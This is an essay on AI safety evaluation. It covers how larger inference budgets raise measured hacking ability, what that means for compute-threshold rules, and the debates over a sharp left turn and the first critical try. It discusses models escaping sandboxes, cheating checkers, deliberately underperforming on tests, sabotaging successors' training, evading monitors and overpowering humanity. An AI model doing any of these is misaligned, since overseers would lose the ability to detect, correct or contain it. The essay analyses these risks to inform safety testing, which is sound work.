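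Many users can afford this at current prices. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) gives figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Claude Fable 5.2 led its index with a score of 65, taking an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It wrote 275 million tokens across nine sets of tests, almost four times the median for competing models. A hundred attempts at one such task would cost about $2,650 and would still take about 45 minutes if run in parallel. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also offers 2.5 times the speed for double the price, which would cut the wait to about 18 minutes.

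### What larger budgets revealed

Until late 2025, larger token budgets rarely changed the results of hacking tests, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from errors. AISI and Irregular found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical tests allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have missed abilities that almost any attacker could afford to use.

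A low token budget also distorts estimates of how fast models are improving. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had a time horizon on hacking tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, both at 80% reliability. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A similar increase would shorten the institute's February estimate of the doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9. Its earlier forecasts may have underestimated the pace of progress partly because its tests stopped too soon.

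Fixed token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the institute's small company network, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues, who also work mainly at AISI, compared the usual budgets with larger ones in other subjects. The table gives the average gain across six models:

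| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

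The usual budgets in the two software tests were already large, so the small gains there don't show that compute is unimportant. In medical advice, by contrast, a budget hundreds of times larger brought almost no gain. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

Newer models generally did better at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. If that continues, a test with a fixed budget will miss more of each new model's ability. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the task set.

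In *MirrorCode*, a programming test designed by Epoch AI and METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of 2,001 checks. Epoch thinks an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. Many programming tests cap spending at $1 to $10 a task, which would have stopped this run after at most 4% of its cost. The longest run Epoch describes took 19 days and cost $2,600. The original programs are public, so the models may have memorised parts of them, but they also rebuilt several that they showed no sign of having memorised.

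Unequal budgets can also make people look better than models. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by joelbkr, gives the example of a 2025 test in which researchers with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best AI agent at reproducing published papers, but had four times as long to do it.

Long runs can now produce successful attacks on the UK's Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Constantin. A tester who stopped every run after 15 hours would have missed at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes.

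### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's frontier AI law. Regulators chose this measure because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable, and because developers can calculate it before training starts.

Ord argues that inference scaling weakens this link. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, well below both thresholds, might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. Few users could afford that for every request, but Ord points out that someone with a few important tasks could increase the compute for those alone by as much as 100,000 times.

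In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked this argument against published test scores. He did the work during a fellowship at MIRI, whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the level in Ord's example. He found diminishing returns to inference compute in every period he examined. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given amount of inference compute. He concluded that thresholds remain useful but should allow for the extra capability that inference can add.

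His figures support Ord's exchange rate better than this conclusion suggests. To match a model with ten times its training compute on a set of science questions, the smaller model needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although Ruiloba Portilla describes it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. Repeating the exchange three times, to get from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ in training compute, would take about 3,000 to 16,000 times more inference compute, a range that includes Ord's 10,000.

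The main disagreement is about how far the exchange can go before performance levels off. Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest that performance usually levels off early, especially on hard tasks. In one comparison, the larger of two OpenAI models gained five times as much per extra token on a test of scientific programming. But he also found that the number of tokens models can benefit from has generally grown over time, so a threshold that works today may work less well for models released in two years.

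Ord doesn't want to abandon training-compute thresholds, because models with the most training compute also benefit from inference and will probably remain the most capable. He suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference, though this would make the rules more complicated. He also suggests regulating models by what they can do in tests with large inference budgets. European regulators already have the power to do this, but California's law doesn't allow it. The EU's code of practice tells developers to take inference compute into account.

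Inference compute can also make the next model more capable. A developer can let a model work for a long time on each problem and then train a successor to give the same answers quickly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by repeating this cycle. Its final network had a rating of 3,055 without searching ahead and 5,185 with search. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Ord thinks a similar cycle might work for language models, though he stresses that it may stall quickly. The EU's rules would count the compute used in such a cycle, but they require oversight only when the developer puts the model on the European market. A company could therefore make large gains before outsiders knew about them.

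### Whether ordinary alignment tests cover long runs

AISI's and Epoch's budget studies measured how often models completed tasks, which reveals little about their alignment. If misbehaviour occurs at a constant rate, testers can still use the rate from short, ordinary alignment tests to calculate the risk in very long runs. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action once in every 100,000 steps on average, independently each time. A 100-step session then has a 0.1% chance of containing at least one such action, and a run of 100,000 steps has a 63% chance.

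The rate probably isn't constant. The worst incidents with Mythos Preview happened in very long sessions, and OpenAI's long-running model kept looking for a way out of its sandbox where earlier models had given up. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Those models were also more capable than earlier ones, so run length may not be the cause. But a model has little opportunity to behave in these ways in a test that lasts a few minutes.

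Repeated attempts cause another problem, since the best-looking attempt may be one in which the model cheated. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 2% of the time and cheats 4% of the time in a way the checker accepts. In an alignment test with single attempts, the model would cheat in about 4% of runs. A user who makes 100 attempts and keeps one that passes will end up with a cheating solution about two thirds of the time, even though the model's tendency to cheat hasn't changed.

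Developers can test long runs directly, but only for fairly common failures. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of them. At $168 per run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks, this would cost about $50,000. For a failure that occurs in one run in 100,000, it would cost about $50 million. A cheaper approach is to measure misbehaviour at several token budgets, as AISI does for success. If the rate per step stays flat between 1 million and 50 million tokens, extrapolating to somewhat longer runs is more reasonable. If the rate rises, ordinary tests underestimate the risk.

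### Price, chips and results that nobody can check

Each extra percentage point takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's example, going from 30% to 60% at the same rate of about five points per doubling would take almost 50 times as many tokens. Irregular therefore recommends tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, because more runs have time to finish. Later it rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that can no longer recover, and an attacker would do better to start again.

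Ord observes that in METR's data on GPT-5 and other models, the length of task that people complete keeps rising in step with their wages, while the length that every AI agent completes eventually levels off as spending rises. METR calls the budget at which people and AI agents give equal value the "expenditure horizon". Above it, The Decoder explains, the person is cheaper. That cost difference offers little protection against an attacker who can't hire a skilled hacker at any price.

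Prices also fall quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis' index drops about 73-fold a year, though his estimates vary widely. At that rate, an attack that costs $100,000 today would cost about $1,400 in a year. Developers who test with very large budgets could therefore get some warning of what ordinary users will soon be able to afford.

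Cheap open models make repeated attempts especially attractive. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token run on AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Claude, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek. If each run had an independent 2% chance of success, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded.

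One group can increase its spending on inference a hundredfold overnight, but all users together can't, because the supply of chips is limited. If every task uses 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once. Ord expects this limit to reduce the impact of the first human-level systems, since there would be fewer copies and each would be expensive to run.

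The need to check results limits the gain in some areas much more than in others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A thousand more attempts wouldn't help much if an expert had to read each one. On HealthBench, models sometimes gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Checking limits hacking much less, because an attacker knows almost at once whether a break-in has worked. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to test each design in a laboratory, so more compute alone would help far less.

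## Where alignment methods get the least chance to be tested

Suppose that a model's time horizon rises tenfold, from four hours to 40. That is about a year of progress at METR's latest estimate of the pace. An expert would need about 20 hours to break into the AI Security Institute's small company network, so a model will usually fail at an attack of that length before the gain and usually succeed after it. The gain could arrive in any of these ways:

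- On day 70 of a 100-day training run, the time horizon leaps from four hours to 40 overnight.
- A new model's time horizon grows at a steady percentage rate during its 100-day run, from four hours to 40. The finished model then replaces a four-hour model.
- A four-hour model is already on sale when somebody publishes scaffolding that lets it complete 40-hour tasks.

Gains of nearly this size do occur after training. In the institute's hacking tests, a larger token budget alone lengthened time horizons about sevenfold.

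### One tenfold gain in three places

Suppose a round of alignment testing and retraining takes ten days, and staff start using a new model one day after its training ends. If containment holds, the overnight leap on day 70 leaves 31 days before the model can do real work. Weekly tests find the gain after three and a half days on average, which leaves time for two full rounds.

Under steady growth, the time horizon also passes 20 hours on day 70, so the developer again has about a month with the dangerous version. But the developer has had an eight-hour version since day 30, and the 40 days in between leave time for four rounds of testing on weaker versions. After release, whoever finds the new method can use it the same evening.

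| Question | Within a run | With a new model | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the test window? | 31 days if containment holds | 31 days, plus 40 earlier days with weaker versions | Often none |
| Who could notice the gain? | The developer's testers | Testers, then staff and outside evaluators | Any user |
| What can the model do meanwhile? | Practice tasks in a sandbox | The same, then work on the company's own systems | Anything users connect it to |
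| Can the developer undo the gain? | Yes, by returning to a checkpoint | Mostly, by withdrawing the model | Partly if hosted, no if the weights are public |
| How many rounds does the developer get? | 2 | 2, plus 4 on weaker versions | 0 before first use |

Testers will notice the leap only if their test tasks are long enough. Scores on one-hour tasks would barely change, because a model that can handle four-hour tasks already passes most of them. After release, millions of people could notice the gain, but the person who does may be a criminal, or may enjoy the better results without telling anyone.

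A leap may recur after the developer returns to a checkpoint, and withdrawing a model doesn't take back anything it has leaked.

By this count, alignment methods get the least testing after release and the most in a new model that improves steadily. If the model leaps overnight, the developer loses the four rounds of testing on weaker versions. Some researchers think this loss matters more than everything else in the table, because the developer would first encounter the stronger model in the middle of a training run, with alignment methods that nobody had tried on a similar model.

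### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expects a leap in ability to undo alignment that had looked sound. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argues in roughly these steps:

1. Some AI will become good at fields far from its training, such as bioengineering and psychology. Humans, after all, reached the Moon although evolution never selected for rocket engineers.
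2. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training tends to produce general ability.
3. Nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards what its developers want.
4. Restraints such as accepting shutdown get in the way of almost any goal, so a much more capable AI will find ways around them.

Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains AIs in games and simulations. The AIs follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove them from a game and answer moral questions well, so the company decides that alignment is easy. Then one system suddenly becomes much more capable. Its skill at judging situations accurately carries over to new fields, but its willingness to be shut down doesn't. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and this led people to enjoy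 food and sex. When people became clever enough, they invented contraception, which let them have sex without reproducing.

The evidence on the fourth step is mixed. In Anthropic's reward hacking study, safety training in conversation did not carry over to tool use, a small example of shallow alignment. But Claude Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, and tests found its inclinations safer.

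Soares wouldn't find the second result reassuring. He predicts that AIs will do increasingly well on alignment tests before the leap, and he admits that this leaves sceptics with little reason to change their minds until it is too late. He might change his own mind if scientists understood intelligence better, or if AIs passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he doesn't specify the levels. That makes the argument hard to test, though it could still be true.

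*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) splits the threat model into separate claims to make it easier to assess. The three main claims are that AI abilities will extend to many fields, that alignment methods that used to work will fail during this change, and that people will be unable to intervene, either because they don't notice the change or because they can't fix alignment in time. The paper treats two further claims as optional: that ability rises in every field at once, and that it rises abruptly.

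The danger continues after training, because several of the mechanisms that Krakovna and colleagues propose would work just as well after release. A model with memory might accumulate knowledge until it reached a critical point, or it might write documents for its own later use. An explanation of how to reason about some subject might let it do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it once needed for a day's. Alignment methods that adjust the weights wouldn't help in these cases, because training is already over.

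Krakovna later noted that a more widely accepted account of the danger requires weaker assumptions than the full argument. Abilities would still have to spread widely and people would have to fail to intervene, but alignment methods would only have to fall short in some way, for example if interpretability tools missed deceptive reasoning.

### Whether human evolution is a guide

Soares's first and third steps both rely on the comparison with humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that this happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. He calculates that if a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal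 dies, but human culture began to preserve some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

On this account, humans leapt ahead because a huge amount of learning had been going to waste. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. Pope argues that to reproduce the leap, a developer would have to build one learning process inside another, give the inner one billions of times more optimisation than the outer one, and leave it unsupervised.

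*Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard is too strict. It would rule out almost every historical comparison, because an example stops counting once somebody explains its cause and finds that the cause doesn't apply directly to AI. That is a fair criticism of his broadest claim, that evolution provides no evidence about AI. Chimpanzees also learn to use tools from each other, so culture alone can't explain the whole difference between them and humans. But Pope does show that the human example is weak evidence for a leap of similar size in one training run.

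Pope allows that progress could be fast, since AIs could speed up AI research or seek out new training data that makes them more capable. Both routes normally take several rounds of training, so on his view sudden gains are more likely between models than within a run. He considers the second route riskier because a model gets its values largely from its training data.

Pope also expects most alignment methods to survive such gains. He listed eight alignment methods and 11 recent advances in capability, and expected none of the advances to interfere disastrously with any of the methods. For instance, training on human feedback should still work when a developer finds a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. His main exception is interpretability, since it depends on a network's internal structure.

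Pope's list consists mostly of separate technical improvements, so it can't show what would happen if ability rose tenfold overnight. But he usefully proposes picking one capability advance and one alignment method at random and measuring whether the advance weakens the method. Developers could run the same test on new scaffolding or larger inference budgets.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also thinks evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he still expects a dangerous change. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) attributes the danger to open-ended autonomous learning, in which the learner produces new ideas, judges which are good, and builds on the good ones indefinitely. He gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics even though nobody gave them new data.

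AIs could already build lasting knowledge on their own in chess and formal mathematics, where software judges the results. People can also do this in fields without such a judge, such as law and business. Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that public models couldn't. They could use a new idea while it remained in their context window, but their lasting knowledge changed only when people retrained them.

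Agents have since started keeping notes between sessions, and the model in *Self-Harness* improved its own scaffolding. But that model still needed tests to judge its changes, so it was far from what Byrnes describes.

An AI that learns without limit keeps discovering options its developers never considered in training. A model might behave well when its only way to finish a job is to ask for permission, but developers can learn little from that about what it will do once it has invented five other ways. Byrnes compares this to how a person's values can change over decades.

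Byrnes also acknowledges an opposing argument. People have opinions about things that nobody can do yet. For example, almost everyone opposes making a super-plague, including people who have no idea how to make one. If an AI learns such preferences well, they could still guide it when it is far more capable than it is now. Byrnes thinks this works while people check each new step, but he doubts that they will keep doing so.

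He thinks the change could happen in a single training run that uses a better method, though a more gradual change, perhaps over a couple of years, is more likely. If models keep learning while customers use them, it could also happen after release. An alignment test from June might then be weak evidence about the same product in December, even if the developer had changed nothing.

### The first dangerous attempt

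Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that even gradual progress includes one step that developers can't practice beforehand. His MIRI essay *AGI Ruin* assumes that at some level of ability a misaligned AI could kill everyone. Developers can't learn to align AIs of that level by trial and error, because nobody would be left to correct the first serious error. They have to develop their methods on weaker systems and trust them to work on stronger ones. Some problems may not appear in the weaker systems. For example, an AI has no incentive to try to replace its programmers until it could plausibly succeed.

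Developers could try to provoke such problems early, in a laboratory. MIRI replies that they would have to anticipate every dangerous problem and reproduce each one realistically enough for the solution to carry over.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that turns against people during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks the book draws too sharp a line between safe and dangerous AI. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Barak (2025) expects abilities to grow continuously, so that smaller accidents give plenty of warning before a fatal one. He doesn't believe that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after such a run.

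Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a comparison, which a reader quotes in the comments on Barak's essay. To find out whether your colleague Bob would make a safe dictator, you could first make him the mock dictator of a small town. But the townspeople could still overpower him, so his good behaviour there would show little about what he would do with an army. Barak responds that there will be many Bobs, each with a little more responsibility than the last, and that all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

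Another comment under the essay explains how that could happen. Suppose misaligned models learn to hide their aims reliably when their time horizon reaches 100 hours, but can't seize power until it reaches 1,000. At METR's pace, going from 100 to 1,000 hours takes a year. A developer could run 36 ten-day rounds of behavioural tests in that year, and a misaligned model would pass all of them.

In that case, it would make little difference to those tests whether the tenfold gain took a year or a night. The extra time would help only if the developer used it on something else, such as interpretability or stronger containment. If models hide their aims imperfectly, as Barak expects, a gradual rise is much safer than a leap, because developers will see some of the problems in weaker models first. Someone who thinks developers can learn nothing useful from weaker models therefore has less reason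 to prefer gradual progress, or to treat a leap within a run as the worst kind of gain.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) accepts that a first critical attempt may come but questions how much follows from it. He points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in conditions that are similar enough and much less dangerous. The key question is whether developers can create such conditions for AI.

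Carlsmith also distinguishes four situations in which AIs could overpower humanity:

- One AI could do it alone.
- Several AIs could do it if they cooperated.
- Many AIs could do it without cooperating, if they all sought power within a short time.
- Many AIs could do it without cooperating over a longer time.

A leap within one company's training run is most likely to produce the first situation, since no other AI would be strong enough to oppose the new one. A gain that spreads after release makes the other situations more likely. If a million copies of a model become more capable in the same week, each copy may be unable to do much alone, but they all share the same flaws.

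Carlsmith thinks people could prevent the first situation by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI. The third would be harder to prevent, because stopping the AIs from communicating wouldn't be enough. The fourth would leave people more time to notice and correct each failure.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for harms that nobody survives. People can learn from smaller harms, as OpenAI did when it changed its containment and training within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. According to a December 2025 review in Lawfare, the larger claim is unproven because nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives.

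### Wide release, trusted access and containment

The argument that gains after release are the most dangerous kind is simpler, because it assumes neither a leap in training nor hidden goals. In the example, a four-hour model passed its tests, and the results were accurate at the time. A month later, new scaffolding made it a 40-hour model that everyone with an account could use, and no rule or habit required anyone to test it again.

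Alignment tests on the four-hour model still provide some evidence, because the weights are the same and millions of conversations have shown how the model usually behaves. But hardly any of those conversations involved a 40-hour task, so the developer knows much less about how the model behaves on long tasks. Those tasks matter more, since Anthropic's worst experiences with Mythos Preview came in very long sessions.

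Other researchers worry more about internal deployment. The new model is the strongest in existence, and its first real use may be to help build its successor. METR warns that agents inside a company could sabotage AI research, copy their weights to outside computers, or use persuasion or threats to win human supporters. It notes that society demands strict security for dangerous pathogens long before anyone uses them.

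In spring 2026, METR tested what a model could do without being caught. According to Wiblin (2026), a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be an evil version of Claude and looking for ways to launch a secret AI deployment. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that a model could exploit weaknesses in the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour. METR did not claim that current agents could take over.

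Sabotage is especially serious because it could spread to the next model. If a model slightly corrupted its successor's alignment training, the company might not find out until the successor was in use. By then, withdrawing the first model would solve only part of the problem. A capability leap in a sandbox creates this risk only if the model gets out or the developer approves it without understanding what has changed.

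A gain within a training run may be the easiest to deal with, because few people can use the model, it is working on practice tasks, and the developer has a checkpoint from the day before. These conditions suit the strategy in Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*. The essay accepts that developers may build a misaligned model despite their best efforts, so it gives priority to safeguards that let them catch and correct the problem.

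In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky warns against relying too much on such corrections, using the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander that operated on Mars for six years. Its engineers couldn't visit it to make repairs, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The new software accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact.

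A training run is much easier to reach than Mars, and its developer can restore yesterday's copy in hours. But a model that has become very good at hacking might interfere with the monitoring, the saved copies or the controls that stop the run. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026 without any reported tampering by the model. Containment protects well against a 40-hour model if the safeguards run on separate systems and the developer tests them regularly, but it would protect much less well against the kind of AI Soares has in mind.

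### Facts that would change the order

The order of the three places depends on a few practical details. The table applies different conditions to the tenfold gain and gives the time left after the developer learns of it:

| Condition | Days left to test | Full rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Leap within a run, and the model gets out the same day | 0 | 0 |
| Leap within a run, but no long tests until training ends | 1 | 0 |
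| Leap within a run, with an extra 30-day wait before staff use | 57 | 5 |
| New model, tested only when finished, harm through staff use | 1 | 0 |
| New model, tested only when finished, harm through outside partners six weeks later | 43 | 4 |
| New scaffolding, found by the developer 30 days before anyone else | 30 | 3 |
| New scaffolding, found first by an attacker | 0 | 0 |

Within a training run, the danger of a leap depends most on whether the model has tools. During pretraining it has none, so the developer has weeks to respond to a leap unless somebody steals the weights. During reinforcement learning, the same leap could happen while the model is running code. If its sandbox has a hole that only a 40-hour model could find, the model might escape within hours of the leap. A leap during pretraining would then be the safest of all these cases, and a leap during reinforcement learning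 one of the worst.

A reliable automatic stop would make reinforcement learning safer, but it wouldn't reveal a capability gain in a model that keeps to its training tasks. Only testing would reveal the gain, and a model that deliberately does badly on tests could delay its discovery until training ends.

The risk from a new model depends largely on how the company introduces it. If the company tests the model only briefly and gives staff broad access from the first day, internal deployment may be the most dangerous step, even if the model improved smoothly. If it tests long tasks throughout training and gives staff access gradually, a new model is probably the safest place for a large gain, because the developer can practise on weaker versions first.

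Gains after release are worse than the table shows when a model's weights are public. A developer that finds new scaffolding 30 days before anyone else can use three rounds to retrain a hosted model and replace it in that time. If the weights are public, those rounds don't protect against people who have already downloaded the old version.
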